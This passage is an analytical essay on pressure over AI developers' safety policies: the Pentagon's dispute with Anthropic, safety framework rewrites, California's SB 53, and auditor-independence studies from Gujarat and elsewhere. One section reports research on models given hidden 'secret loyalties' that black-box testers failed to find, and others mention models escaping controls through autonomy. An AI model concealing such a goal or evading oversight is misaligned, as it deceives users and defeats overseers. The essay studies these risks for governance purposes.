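Hegseth had relied on two laws, one covering defence procurement and the other, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), covering purchasing across the government. Anthropic had to challenge the designations in separate courts, as it explained in its brief to the appeals court in Washington (Anthropic, 2026).

In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin blocked the first designation on 26 March while the case continued. Semafor's *A US judge blocked the Pentagon's designation of Anthropic* notes that the Pentagon could still use other suppliers. In August, Lin ruled that the designation was unlawful and violated Anthropic's right to free speech. She found that the government had acted on "a desire to make a public example" of the company. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering, replied that Anthropic was still a designated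 risk, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a 'supply chain risk' despite court ruling*. He was right, because the second designation remained in force.

The appeals court upheld that designation by two votes to one on 25 September. The law firm Steptoe describes the court's reasoning in *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026). The government had shown that Claude had refused to answer researchers' questions at one agency, and that Anthropic had said a possible operation would break its terms. The majority found that the department reasonably feared people could die if Claude refused to cooperate during active operations. It also held that FASCSA does not require the company to have bad intentions, though Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, who dissented, thought it did.

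The majority also worried that Anthropic could change how Claude behaved. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the government dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the government version after deployment. The court considered it enough that Anthropic had trained the model and could in theory supply updates. That reasoning could apply to almost any AI supplier. Anthropic had also resolved the refusals that the court cited.

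In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, and MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their argument that Hegseth announced his conclusion before producing the reasons for it. On 18 November, the administration urged the court to refuse (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Two days later, Michael repeated that Anthropic was a supply chain risk.

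### Who should decide on lawful military use

The government's argument is partly about democracy. Voters elect a president who commands the armed forces, and Congress and the courts limit what the forces may do, but nobody elects Anthropic. After an early ruling in April, Acting Attorney General Todd Blanche said that military authority belongs to the president and the department, "not a tech company". The argument is also practical, because commanders need to know that the tools they rely on will work, and a supplier that interprets its own terms could object during an operation.

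In a television interview quoted in Freedom Bunker's *"Definitely" A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), Michael argued on practical grounds that weapons developers are part of the department's supply chain, so a product they may not use for weapons is a risk to it. But he described Anthropic's terms as banning weapons development and battlefield management, a much broader ban than the two prohibitions in the court's account.

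Anthropic accepts that the military, not the company, makes military decisions. But Amodei argued that today's models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human, so using them this way would endanger soldiers and civilians. On surveillance, he argued that AI can combine scattered, individually harmless records into a detailed picture of anyone's life, and that the law does not yet address this. Limiting AI to lawful uses offers little protection if the law doesn't cover such surveillance.

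Both sides can be partly right. A company shouldn't be able to veto military policy, and Anthropic could not, because the Pentagon could buy from someone else. Anthropic's lawyer made this point at a hearing in May, according to Bloomberg's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026). It is harder to say whether the government may also stop its contractors from using the product. The practical argument supports such a ban for systems that soldiers depend on, but it is weaker for software such as a contractor's accounting system.

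### Why Anthropic suspended Claude Fable 5

Government action also caused Anthropic to suspend Claude Fable 5 and the more powerful Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026. On 12 June, Anthropic received an export control order that barred all foreign nationals from using the two models, including those who lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company said it had to disable both models for every customer to ensure compliance (quoted in Willison, 2026). The order cited national security but gave no details of the concern.

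Anthropic restored access on 1 July, a little over 18 days later, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. The order came from the Department of Commerce, and it is unclear whether it was connected to the Pentagon dispute. It restricted who could use the models but did not require Anthropic to change their safeguards. It also prevented outside evaluators who used the ordinary service from running either model during those weeks.

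### Which kinds of pressure changed behaviour

| Lever | Who used it | Company's response | Did behaviour change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investigations that could lead to fines or blocking | Ofcom and the European Commission, against X | New restrictions, some within days | Partly; far fewer public images, but reporters still obtained sexualised ones |
| Temporary blocking | Indonesia and Malaysia, against Grok | The same January restrictions | Partly; the separate effect is unknown |
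| Contract terms | The Pentagon, against its AI suppliers | OpenAI accepted all lawful uses with conditions; Anthropic refused | Not at Anthropic |
| Procurement ban | The Pentagon, against Anthropic | Lawsuits in two courts | No; Anthropic kept both limits |
| Export control order | The Department of Commerce, against Anthropic | Both models disabled the same day | Yes, until 1 July |

The export control order worked fastest because it required one clear action and gave Anthropic little choice. The procurement ban was expensive but left the company a choice. Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* reports that Anthropic claims to have lost billions of dollars in business. The company still raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares in November. A smaller company that depended on defence contractors might have given in.

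X changed Grok before any regulator had fined it over the images. The threat of fines probably contributed, but the public outcry, the blocks in Asia and the risk of removal from the app stores may have too. X's promise to block images where they are illegal and the restrictions Ofcom secured for UK users suggest that the law mattered. Ofcom's clearest success involved a fault in X's age checks, where it could demand evidence, identify a specific problem and ask X to correct it.

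Vergnolle writes that European officials are themselves under pressure from the US administration to enforce the Digital Services Act less strictly. Europe's demand for tighter safeguards on Grok could therefore weaken for reasons unrelated to how well those safeguards work.

### A government that buys, regulates and tests

The US government is both a customer and a regulator of AI developers, so it is not a neutral party in disputes over their safety policies. In July 2025, six days after Grok had praised Hitler, the Pentagon announced contracts of up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. The government also tests unreleased models through the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which is part of the Department of Commerce, the department that issued the order on Fable 5. Because the government did not explain its concern in the letter to Anthropic, outsiders cannot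 tell whether the center's tests influenced the order.

These roles can conflict. As a customer, the Pentagon wanted Claude without the two limits. It then gathered the evidence that Claude was a risk, and its secretary made the decision. The appeals court asked only whether that decision was reasonable and, because national security was involved, interpreted unclear parts of the law in the government's favour. According to a CNBC report cited by Freedom Bunker, the military still used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks had collapsed. The designation may still have been justified, since an army can depend on a product and want to replace it, but a department that wants better terms has a reason to exaggerate the risk.

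Dillingham, Pimpale and Bowman, writing for the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, describe a less visible danger. A model could have a "secret loyalty", meaning it has learned in training to favour a particular person or group without telling its users. Government testers have good reason to look for loyalty to a developer or a foreign state, but much less reason to look for loyalty to the officials they work for.

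A company might introduce such a bias without being asked, in the hope of better treatment from the executive branch, which awards contracts, controls export licences for chips and can bring competition cases. Dillingham and colleagues offer no evidence that this has happened. The Pentagon made its demand of Anthropic openly, which allowed Anthropic to contest it in court. A hidden bias would be much harder to challenge, because few people would know about it.

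Such a bias would also be hard to detect. In one experiment that Dillingham and colleagues cite, researchers planted a hidden goal in a model and asked several teams to find it. Only teams with access to the model's weights and training data found it, while a team with only black-box access, which is all that most outside evaluators have, failed.

Dillingham and colleagues want Congress to create a technical team outside the executive branch, with a legal right to test the models the government uses. The team would still answer to politicians, but they would at least have different interests from the officials who buy the models. Dillingham and colleagues suggest that, until the team exists, independent researchers test the commercial versions, because many officials use the same ones as the public. This would not cover the special versions used in classified work, where a hidden loyalty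 could do the most damage.

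## Safety frameworks that developers write and rewrite

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic published a new version of its safety framework that dropped its best-known commitment, a pledge to pause if it could not make its models safe enough. It did so on its own initiative, largely because its competitors had not made the same promise. The same day, Hegseth gave the company three days to accept the Pentagon's terms, but Anthropic resisted the government's threats over its limits on military use. There is no sign that the two events were connected.

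Safety frameworks are useful to watchdogs because anyone can compare a company's published promises with what it says when it releases a model. But the company can change those promises. If a rule would delay a profitable model, the company can follow the rule, break it, or rewrite it before the release. A watchdog can allege a breach if the company breaks the rule, but after a rewrite it can only argue that the new rule is worse. The company can then reply that it has learned something since it wrote the old one.

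### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

OpenAI published its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* in December 2023 and replaced it with the *Preparedness Framework* in April 2025. The table compares the two versions.

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Release | Only if the risk with safeguards in place is "medium" or lower | A model with High capability needs safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
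| Further development | Only if the risk with safeguards in place is "high" or lower | At Critical capability, development halts until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards |
| Main areas covered | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; persuasion; model autonomy | Biological and chemical weapons; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| Outside checks | Independent third parties audit the risk ratings, as often as OpenAI decides | Third parties test models if OpenAI thinks a release warrants it and such testing is available |
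| Rivals | No provision | OpenAI may adjust its safeguards if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable ones |

Some of these changes have good technical reasons. Under the 2023 version, OpenAI would test a model's dangerous capabilities, add safeguards and run the same tests again. A model that had learned to refuse the test questions would look safe, even if a determined user could trick it into answering. OpenAI called this approach "flawed" in 2025 and said it would examine each safeguard directly instead. In both versions, though, an internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, the chief executive or a deputy decides, and the board can overrule them.

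*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, says the new version is clearer about how tests and safeguards fit together. But the review objects that OpenAI does not state how confident it must be that a safeguard works, so the document "isn't much of a commitment". Under the old version, an outsider could have checked whether OpenAI had released a model it rated "high", but it is much harder to show that OpenAI was wrong to find a risk "sufficiently" reduced.

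Fortune (2025) reported that the clause on rivals also drew criticism. OpenAI reasons that its strict safeguards do less to protect the public if another company has already released a dangerous system, because attackers can use that system instead. To use the clause, OpenAI must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that adjusting its own safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce the adjustment and remain more protective than the rival.

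The last condition stops OpenAI from undercutting the rival, but it still allows the least careful developer to lower everyone else's standards. OpenAI also decides for itself what counts as a meaningful increase. In a hypothetical case, if five developers relaxed their safeguards and each added 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a disaster, each could call its own contribution negligible, but together they would add one percentage point. The duty to announce an adjustment would at least let outsiders challenge it.

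### Anthropic's version 3.0

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, before OpenAI had a framework. The policy defined capability levels and the safeguards required at each. According to *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, Anthropic originally committed to pausing development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level.

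Semafor reported that under version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The policy separates recommendations for the whole industry from Anthropic's own plans. It also introduces a "Frontier Safety Roadmap" of planned safety work and "Risk Reports", and sets out a process for external review of the reports.

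Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told Time that stopping training while competitors continued would not help anyone. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, made a more detailed case in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. He expected some people to be upset about the move away from "hard commitments", but he pointed out that Anthropic had always been able to revise the policy and had warned in earlier versions that it might drop key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

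That is a fair defence against the charge that Anthropic broke its word, but it also means the old pledge was weaker than many people thought. Karnofsky acknowledged that it had been easy to get the impression that Anthropic was binding itself. Employees, customers, legislators and others who relied on that impression had less protection than they believed.

Chris Painter of METR raised another objection in the same Time article. Under the old policy, a model reaching a particular level could set off an alarm and stop development. He feared that without such thresholds, danger could grow gradually and never prompt a decision to stop.

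The new version does give outside reviewers an argument to examine in the risk reports, and SecureBio has already reviewed part of one report. But if a reviewer finds the argument unconvincing and Anthropic has no significant lead, the company isn't obliged to pause, and Anthropic itself judges whether its lead is significant.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) lists four more versions between 2 April and 8 July. For most revisions, Anthropic publishes a "redline", a copy with the changes marked, so watchdogs can easily see what is different. The list has no redline for 3.0, the most important revision, so outsiders had to make the comparison themselves. Because 3.0 was a complete rewrite, a redline might not have been very readable.

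### OpenAI's changes after the summer of 2026

In July, two of OpenAI's regular critics told Fortune (2026) that the models behind the attack on Hugging Face appeared to meet the definition of Critical cybersecurity capability, the highest level in OpenAI's own framework. The critics were Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, and Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, a watchdog that monitors AI companies' promises. A model meets the definition if, for example, it can "devise and execute end-to-end novel strategies for cyberattacks against hardened targets" from only a high-level goal. If the critics were right, OpenAI should have stopped developing those models until it had specified suitable safeguards.

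OpenAI did not give those models the label. On 7 August, it determined that another model, Astra, might have Critical capability. It confirmed this on 1 September in *Path to Astra*, calling Astra the first model it had placed at that level. Outsiders could not settle the dispute because OpenAI owns the models, runs the tests and applies the definition.

In OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, the company announced several changes:

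- It had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release for two weeks, and was still holding back its largest planned training run.
- It now required stronger isolation for software that runs code written by a model.
- It extended its monitoring to all reinforcement learning and evaluations in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. Previously it had concentrated on the work it considered riskiest. OpenAI estimated that monitoring uses computing power equal to about 20% of what the monitored models use to run.

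OpenAI also promised to "evolve" the Preparedness Framework, and Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reported that a rewrite was under way. The company said it was responding to more than the Hugging Face attack. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to turn these practices into rules. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described the company's safeguards from training to release.

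These measures are stricter than the old ones. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but its post announcing that Astra had reached that level still linked to the April 2025 version. The halt clause applies only until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards, so the company can end the halt by writing a standard that it considers good enough. OpenAI did keep many Astra workloads paused until they met the new requirements, which suggests that it took the requirements seriously, but no outsider had to approve them.

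### Should a commitment give way to competition?

Developers have two main arguments for revising their frameworks. The first is that the early thresholds were guesses. OpenAI admitted in 2023 that its risk levels were "speculative" and would change with further research. The attack on Hugging Face in the summer of 2026 supports this argument, because it happened during an internal test and OpenAI had concentrated its monitoring on other work. A company that could not change its 2023 rules would have struggled to fix that gap in its monitoring. But the argument only justifies changes based on new evidence about danger. A rival's release is not such evidence, because it does not make a company's own model less dangerous.

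The second argument is about competition. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the chance of a catastrophe is 2% if a careful company leads the industry and 4% if a careless one does. If the careful company pauses alone and loses its lead, it doubles the risk. But its pause might also persuade rivals or governments to slow down, which would reduce the risk to 1%. If the chance of persuading them is *p*, the expected risk after a pause is

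*p* × 1% + (1 − *p*) × 4% = 4% − 3*p*%

This is below 2% only if *p* is greater than two thirds. Someone who thinks rivals would ignore a pause will therefore agree with Kaplan, while someone who thinks a pause would lead governments to act may not. The result also depends on the company being right that it is more careful than its rivals, which every developer has a reason to believe about itself.

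The objection is that a pledge to pause constrains a company only once it has a dangerous model and rivals are close behind, and under version 3.0 the pledge no longer applies in exactly those circumstances. The pledge therefore fails when outsiders need it most. Being honest about a weak promise doesn't make it more useful to a watchdog, even though Anthropic would probably have abandoned the old pledge under enough pressure and it is better for the public to know this in advance.

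OpenAI's August pause is some evidence that a company will accept delays even when its rivals don't stop. But the pause followed the attack on Hugging Face, and OpenAI chose its length. A developer could also promise to pause if named rivals do the same. Each developer would then need a way to check that the others were complying, as with the proposed agreement against opaque designs.

### What California's SB 53 adds

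Until 2026, a company that broke its own framework mainly risked bad publicity. California's *SB 53* (2025), which took effect in January 2026, made some of these promises enforceable. Its framework requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million that train models using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must write, publish and comply with a framework, and review it at least once a year, according to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025).

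If the developer makes a "material modification", it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Another law firm, DLA Piper (2025), points out that the law does not define that term. A company could therefore argue that a small change in wording doesn't count. The public may also learn of a change only after the company has started to act on it.

SB 53 also bans misleading statements about compliance. The state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, at most 0.2% of the annual revenue of any company subject to the framework requirements. A public finding that a company broke its own safety rules might hurt it more than the fine.

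The law lists the subjects a framework must cover, such as the security of model weights, the response to serious incidents and the risks of using models internally. It sets no minimum standard for any of them. A developer has to describe how it decides whether a model is too dangerous to release, but it can choose the threshold, the test and the safeguards. In Johnston's summary, a developer must adopt a "voluntary safety plan" of its choice, communicate honestly about it and not violate it.

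This lets the attorney general act against a company that breaks its own rule but not against one that deletes the rule and explains why. It also gives developers a reason to write vaguer rules, since a precise promise is easier to break. A legal minimum would reduce this problem, but legislators would then have to choose thresholds, and the developers' own early choices did not last long.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework explaining how its practices align with SB 53 and EU rules. It kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation of its approach, including practices that "go beyond current legal requirements". Having two documents makes it easier to see what OpenAI considers a legal duty, but may also allow the company to argue that promises found only in the Preparedness Framework are not binding under SB 53. Other statutes require audits,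 while SB 53 mainly requires companies to keep the promises they choose to make.

### The allegation about GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project made the first prominent allegation under SB 53 within weeks of the law taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.3‑Codex System Card*, the model was the first release that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. It did so as a precaution, without "definitive evidence" that the model had reached the threshold.

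Under the 2025 framework, the High label triggers several requirements, including safeguards against misalignment before "large-scale internal deployment". Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*, reported the Midas Project's allegation that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

OpenAI replied that it needed these safeguards only if a model combined High cyber capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified the meaning in the safety report released with GPT-5.3-Codex. It also said the model had not shown long-range autonomy in OpenAI's tests, and that its internal experts agreed.

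The dispute depends on where the condition appears in the framework's table, which lists risks in one column and required safeguards in another. The words "in conjunction with a Long-range Autonomy capability" are in the risk column, where they describe how a model could escape OpenAI's controls. The safeguards column states the requirement without any condition, so a literal reading supports the Midas Project. Calvin also thought the meaning was clear and accused OpenAI of calling its rules ambiguous instead of admitting that it had not followed or updated them.

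OpenAI's reading has some support elsewhere in the document. An appendix lists several ways to show that a misaligned model would not cause severe harm, including showing that it cannot act autonomously. If GPT-5.3-Codex could not act autonomously, OpenAI could have met the purpose of the rule. But the framework also calls for a written report on the safeguards, including evidence that they work, so a company that relies on this argument should be able to produce that report.

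The evidence about autonomy was also incomplete. OpenAI said it had no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relied on substitute tests. The Midas Project answered that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. That makes OpenAI's conclusion less certain but does not disprove it, because a model can do well on long programming tasks and still be unable to carry out a whole cyberattack. Outsiders could read the disputed clause but had to rely on OpenAI's account of the tests.

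OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied with SB 53. The attorney general's office told Nolan that it could not confirm or deny any investigation, and no public finding appears to have settled whether OpenAI complied. Bonta did not bring either claim in his November lawsuit directly under SB 53.

The timing of the clarification matters more than the outcome. If OpenAI had rewritten the clause and published a justification before releasing the model, the Midas Project would have had little basis for alleging a breach, even with the same model and safeguards. If a company can clarify a disputed rule in the same document that announces a release, outsiders can do little to hold the company to that rule.

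### OpenAI's subpoenas to its critics

Encode and the Midas Project do not need access to OpenAI's models, so OpenAI cannot punish them by withdrawing access. But in 2025, it used another form of pressure against them and several other non-profits that had criticised the company.

Elon Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, was suing the company over its plan to restructure as a for-profit business. Parties to a lawsuit can subpoena relevant documents from people outside the case. Calvin wrote on X in October 2025 that a sheriff's deputy had delivered a subpoena to his home in August. The subpoena was for his private messages with California legislators, students and former OpenAI employees. At the time, Encode was campaigning for SB 53, which the governor signed in late September.

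OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, defended the subpoena. Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk's side, and Kwon said OpenAI wanted to know why Encode had joined the case and who was funding it. These are reasonable questions, since a company could secretly use a non-profit to attack a competitor. Participants in a lawsuit can also expect some scrutiny from the other side.

Calvin replied that Musk did not fund Encode and accused OpenAI of using the lawsuit as a pretext to intimidate critics. Johnston, who had also received a subpoena, said he would gladly have told OpenAI that Musk did not fund the Midas Project. He said the company had in effect asked for a list of every journalist, congressional office and former employee his group had spoken to about the restructuring. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great".

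OpenAI's stated purpose explains the questions about funding much better than it explains the demands for lists of contacts or messages about a state bill. Lawyers often ask for more than they expect to get, so this doesn't prove that the company wanted to intimidate anyone. Recipients can object, and a judge can narrow the request. Calvin said he did not hand over the documents. But a small non-profit has to pay a lawyer to object, while a large company can send such requests at little cost.

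A subpoena can also affect people who never receive one. A former employee may stop talking to a non-profit if the company might obtain the messages. The subpoenas did not silence Calvin and Johnston, who continued to criticise OpenAI in 2026, but it is much harder to find out whether the subpoenas deterred anyone from contacting them.

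## The Gujarat experiment on who hires the auditor

It is hard to tell whether pressure has changed what a watchdog publishes, because nobody can read the report it would have written without that pressure. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) gets around this problem for pollution audits in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. It compares auditors' reports with a second team's measurements at the same factories. Some factories had hired their own auditors, while others had to accept one chosen at random.

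### How the ordinary system worked

In 1996, Gujarat's High Court introduced a yearly audit for plants that could cause heavy pollution. Each plant chose and paid its own audit firm. The auditors visited three times a year, sampled the wastewater and chimney gases, and reported the results to the plant and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

As safeguards, the rules required audit teams to hold degrees in subjects such as chemistry and environmental engineering and to renew their certification every two years. A firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row, and the board could strike off auditors who filed false reports.

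Even so, regulators, auditors and plants all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $500) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile factory cost about 40,000, so many auditors probably skipped some measurements. Because the board did little with the reports, manufacturers went to court to have the scheme abolished. In 2010, the court kept the scheme and told the board to make sure the data "does not collect dust", according to a teaching case from Harvard Kennedy School (2016).

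### What the researchers changed

The experiment covered 473 plants, mostly textile factories, around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. For the audits of 2009 and 2010, the researchers randomly placed 233 plants in a reformed system and left 240 in the ordinary one. The reform had four parts:

- *Random assignment.* The researchers drew an auditor for each plant, and the plant had to use that auditor.
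- *Fixed pay from a central pool.* Auditors received 45,000 rupees per audit from money raised for the study, whatever they reported.
- *Back-checks.* Staff from engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings. They arrived unannounced, typically about ten days after the auditor, and measured the same pollutants in the same places.
- *Pay for accuracy.* In the second year, the half of the auditors whose readings best matched the back-checks earned 52,500 rupees per audit. The next quarter earned 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

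Near the end of the second year, the colleges also back-checked some plants in the ordinary system, without warning the auditors there. This gave the researchers an independent measurement for both groups. The colleges had no reason to compete for the auditors' work, because the rules assigned the two to different classes of plant.

Pollution varies from day to day, so an honest auditor and an honest back-checker can get different results. Plants also knew when the auditor was coming and could run more cleanly that day, which may explain part of the difference between the two sets of readings. But plants in the reformed system knew the date too.

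### What the auditors reported

The clearest sign of false reporting was in the readings for soot and dust, which had a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre. In the ordinary system, auditors reported 93% of plants as within the limit and 73% as in a narrow band between three quarters of the limit and the limit. The back-checks found only 19% of plants in that band and 59% over the limit. They also found more very low readings than the auditors had reported, so some auditors may have written down a safe number without measuring, even at plants that were cleaner than that number.

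The next table covers all the pollutants. The figures for the reformed system are calculated from the paper's regression estimates.

| Share of readings within the legal limit | Ordinary system | Reformed system |
|---|---|---|
| According to the back-checks | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| According to the auditors | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Difference | 28.8 points | 5.4 points |

The reform thus removed about 80% of the false reports of compliance. Auditors in the ordinary system reported about 35 readings over the limit for every 100 that the back-checks found, compared with about 86 under the reform.

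The 35% is far below the 90% that Ghanem and Al-Bander assumed for auditors paid by the company they audit. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the 35% includes breaches that auditors missed by not measuring, but the gap suggests that 90% could be far too optimistic where oversight is weak.

The same audit firms reported more pollution when the plant was not their customer, so any tendency for better auditors to volunteer for the reformed system doesn't explain the results. In 2010, 15 of the 34 firms worked under both systems at once. Duflo and colleagues compared each firm's reports under the two systems and found that a reading was 18 percentage points less likely to be within the limit under the reform.

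### Whether the factories polluted less

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at plants in both groups. Average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group, almost entirely because of cleaner waste water. Water pollution was 0.30 standard deviations lower, although the evidence for this figure alone is weaker. For a common measure of organic waste, a drop of that size would be about 60 milligrams per litre, twice the legal limit of 30, but the back-checks had found an average of 191 at plants that discharged their waste water without further treatment.

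The effect on air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the research centre behind the study, says that plants cut "air and water pollutants by 28 percent", a broader claim than the article's results support. A few extremely dirty plants in the ordinary system also contributed to the overall effect, which fell to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations when the researchers capped the most extreme readings. They argue that the readings were genuine, because those plants had a record of violations.

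The dirtiest plants made nearly all the improvement, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. This matches how the board punished violations. It threatened to close the plant or cut off its power in over 70% of cases where an inspection found pollution more than ten times over the limit, but in under 10% of cases where pollution was less than 50% over. An accurate report therefore made a real difference only to plants likely to face these penalties.

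The researchers also tested more frequent government inspections, a test they describe in *Truth-telling by third-party audits and the response of polluting firms* (2013), a report to one of the study's funders. Doubling inspections from about two to four a year led to more citations for violations, but pollution did not fall significantly in a preliminary analysis. The researchers think this was because an inspection was still several steps away from a penalty.

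### Which part of the reform worked

The experiment shows the effect of the whole package. With only 473 plants, the researchers could not test each part in a separate group, so the evidence in the last column is weaker than the main results.

| Part | What it changed for the auditor | Evidence of a separate effect |
|---|---|---|
| Random assignment | A bad report no longer loses the client, and a reputation for leniency no longer attracts new ones | None |
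| Fixed central pay | The plant can't make the fee depend on the result, and the fee covers real measurements | None; extra income alone can't explain why the same firm reported differently under the two systems |
| Back-checks | A false report is more likely to come to light | Some; auditors in the ordinary system became more accurate after a recent back-check |
| Pay for accuracy | The least accurate auditors earn 17,500 rupees less per audit than the most accurate | Reported pollution jumped by 0.26 standard deviations when this pay began, but all the auditors in the reformed system received it at the same time |

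In the invented example at the start, random assignment would give the auditor less to lose by publishing bad news, and back-checks would make it riskier to stay quiet.

Higher pay would probably have achieved little without the back-checks. Doing the measurements properly cost an auditor about 26,000 rupees more than skipping them, but the new fee was only 21,000 rupees above the ordinary system's average. An auditor who took the higher fee and kept inventing numbers undetected would have made more money in the first year. But an auditor with five plants made 15 visits a year. If each visit had an independent 20% chance of a back-check, the chance of going the whole year without one was 0.8¹⁵, or about 3.5%.

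The other parts also depend on each other. If plants can still choose their auditor, auditors still have a reason to be known as lenient, despite back-checks. If the researchers had assigned auditors at random but kept the old price, the fee would not have covered the cost of the work. Under the full reform, a plant could still have offered a bribe, but the bribe would have had to be large enough to make up for the auditor's risk of being caught.

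The study lasted only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that the effect could weaken if back-checkers and auditors began to collude. They tentatively estimate that the reform cost $1,300 per plant and brought benefits of $7,300, mainly from lower pollution.

### What happened after the experiment

The board's leaders approved the reform in 2012 but needed the High Court's permission to change a system the court had created. The board introduced random assignment and fixed fees in January 2015, according to *Using evidence to improve pollution regulation in India* (2019), a review by 3ie, which had helped fund the study. New software assigned auditors automatically so officials could not influence the choice.

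The board kept the parts of the experiment that make auditors less dependent on the plants, but it did not introduce back-checks, which show whether an auditor told the truth. In 2019, its officials were still examining the auditors' paperwork instead of sending anyone to repeat the measurements. 3ie suggests that the reason could be a lack of money or staff, or the influence of existing auditors. Without back-checks, it is difficult to know whether the reports stayed accurate.

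Random assignment has lasted longer. In April 2020, the board announced that it would again allot auditors "through randomization", according to Simpliance's *Gujarat Pollution Control Board (GPCB) Issues Office Orders* (2020). Two other states, Odisha and Andhra Pradesh, considered similar reforms but had not adopted them by 2019. Neither had a system of outside auditors to build on.

In 2025, India's environment ministry issued national rules on environmental audits. The rules provide for assigning auditors at random, according to Policy Circle's *Environment Audit Rules 2025*. But Mongabay-India's *External auditors to supplement monitoring efforts of pollution authorities* (2025) notes that companies can also hire auditors to check their own compliance, which brings back part of the old arrangement.

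Some readers thought the experiment's result was too obvious to need a trial. The blogger gulzar05 (2015) called the old system a "disingenuous" baseline because he found it surprising that anyone let factories choose their own auditors, though he credited the study with creating the momentum for reform. The old system may have been poor, but AI developers still choose most of their outside evaluators.

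### Factory audits

Clothing brands and other large buyers use auditors to check their suppliers' factories for problems such as unsafe conditions. Either the buyer or the supplier may pay for the audit. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Hugill, Short and Toffel (2021) found that auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid, based on nearly 17,000 audits at nearly 6,000 suppliers around the world.

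Audit teams also reported fewer violations when they had less training or experience, when all their members were men, and when they had visited the same factory before. The last result may mean that auditors become more lenient towards people they know, or that the factory had fixed the problems they found the first time.

This study is much larger than the Gujarat experiment and covers many countries, but it is weaker evidence about cause and effect. Nobody assigned the payment method at random, so factories that pay for their own audits may differ in other ways from those that don't. The researchers also compared audits only with other audits, whereas the Gujarat team had a second measurement from the same plant. Poorly trained auditors also found less, so independence is not the only thing that affects an audit.

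### Credit ratings

A credit rating is an agency's judgement of how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. The agency Standard and Poor's (S&P) originally charged the investors who used its ratings. In 1974, four years after its rival Moody's, it began charging the companies that issued the bonds instead. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used this four-year gap to study the effect of who pays.

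Jiang and colleagues compared S&P's and Moody's ratings of the same bonds. While S&P charged investors and Moody's charged issuers, S&P gave lower ratings. After S&P also began charging issuers, its ratings rose and the difference disappeared. In the published version, they reported that S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where it had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, either because it expected higher fees or because the bond was of lower quality. This pattern makes it less likely that an unrelated change at S&P in 1974 explains the result.

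More recent evidence is less clear. *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?* (Qin and Zhou, 2025) compared three agencies paid by issuers with Egan-Jones, which investors pay. Among the issuer-paid agencies, S&P's ratings were stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones's, while Fitch's were less strict and no more accurate. But the agencies also differ in their staff and methods, so this comparison is weaker evidence about the effect of payment than a study that follows one agency through a change in who pays it.

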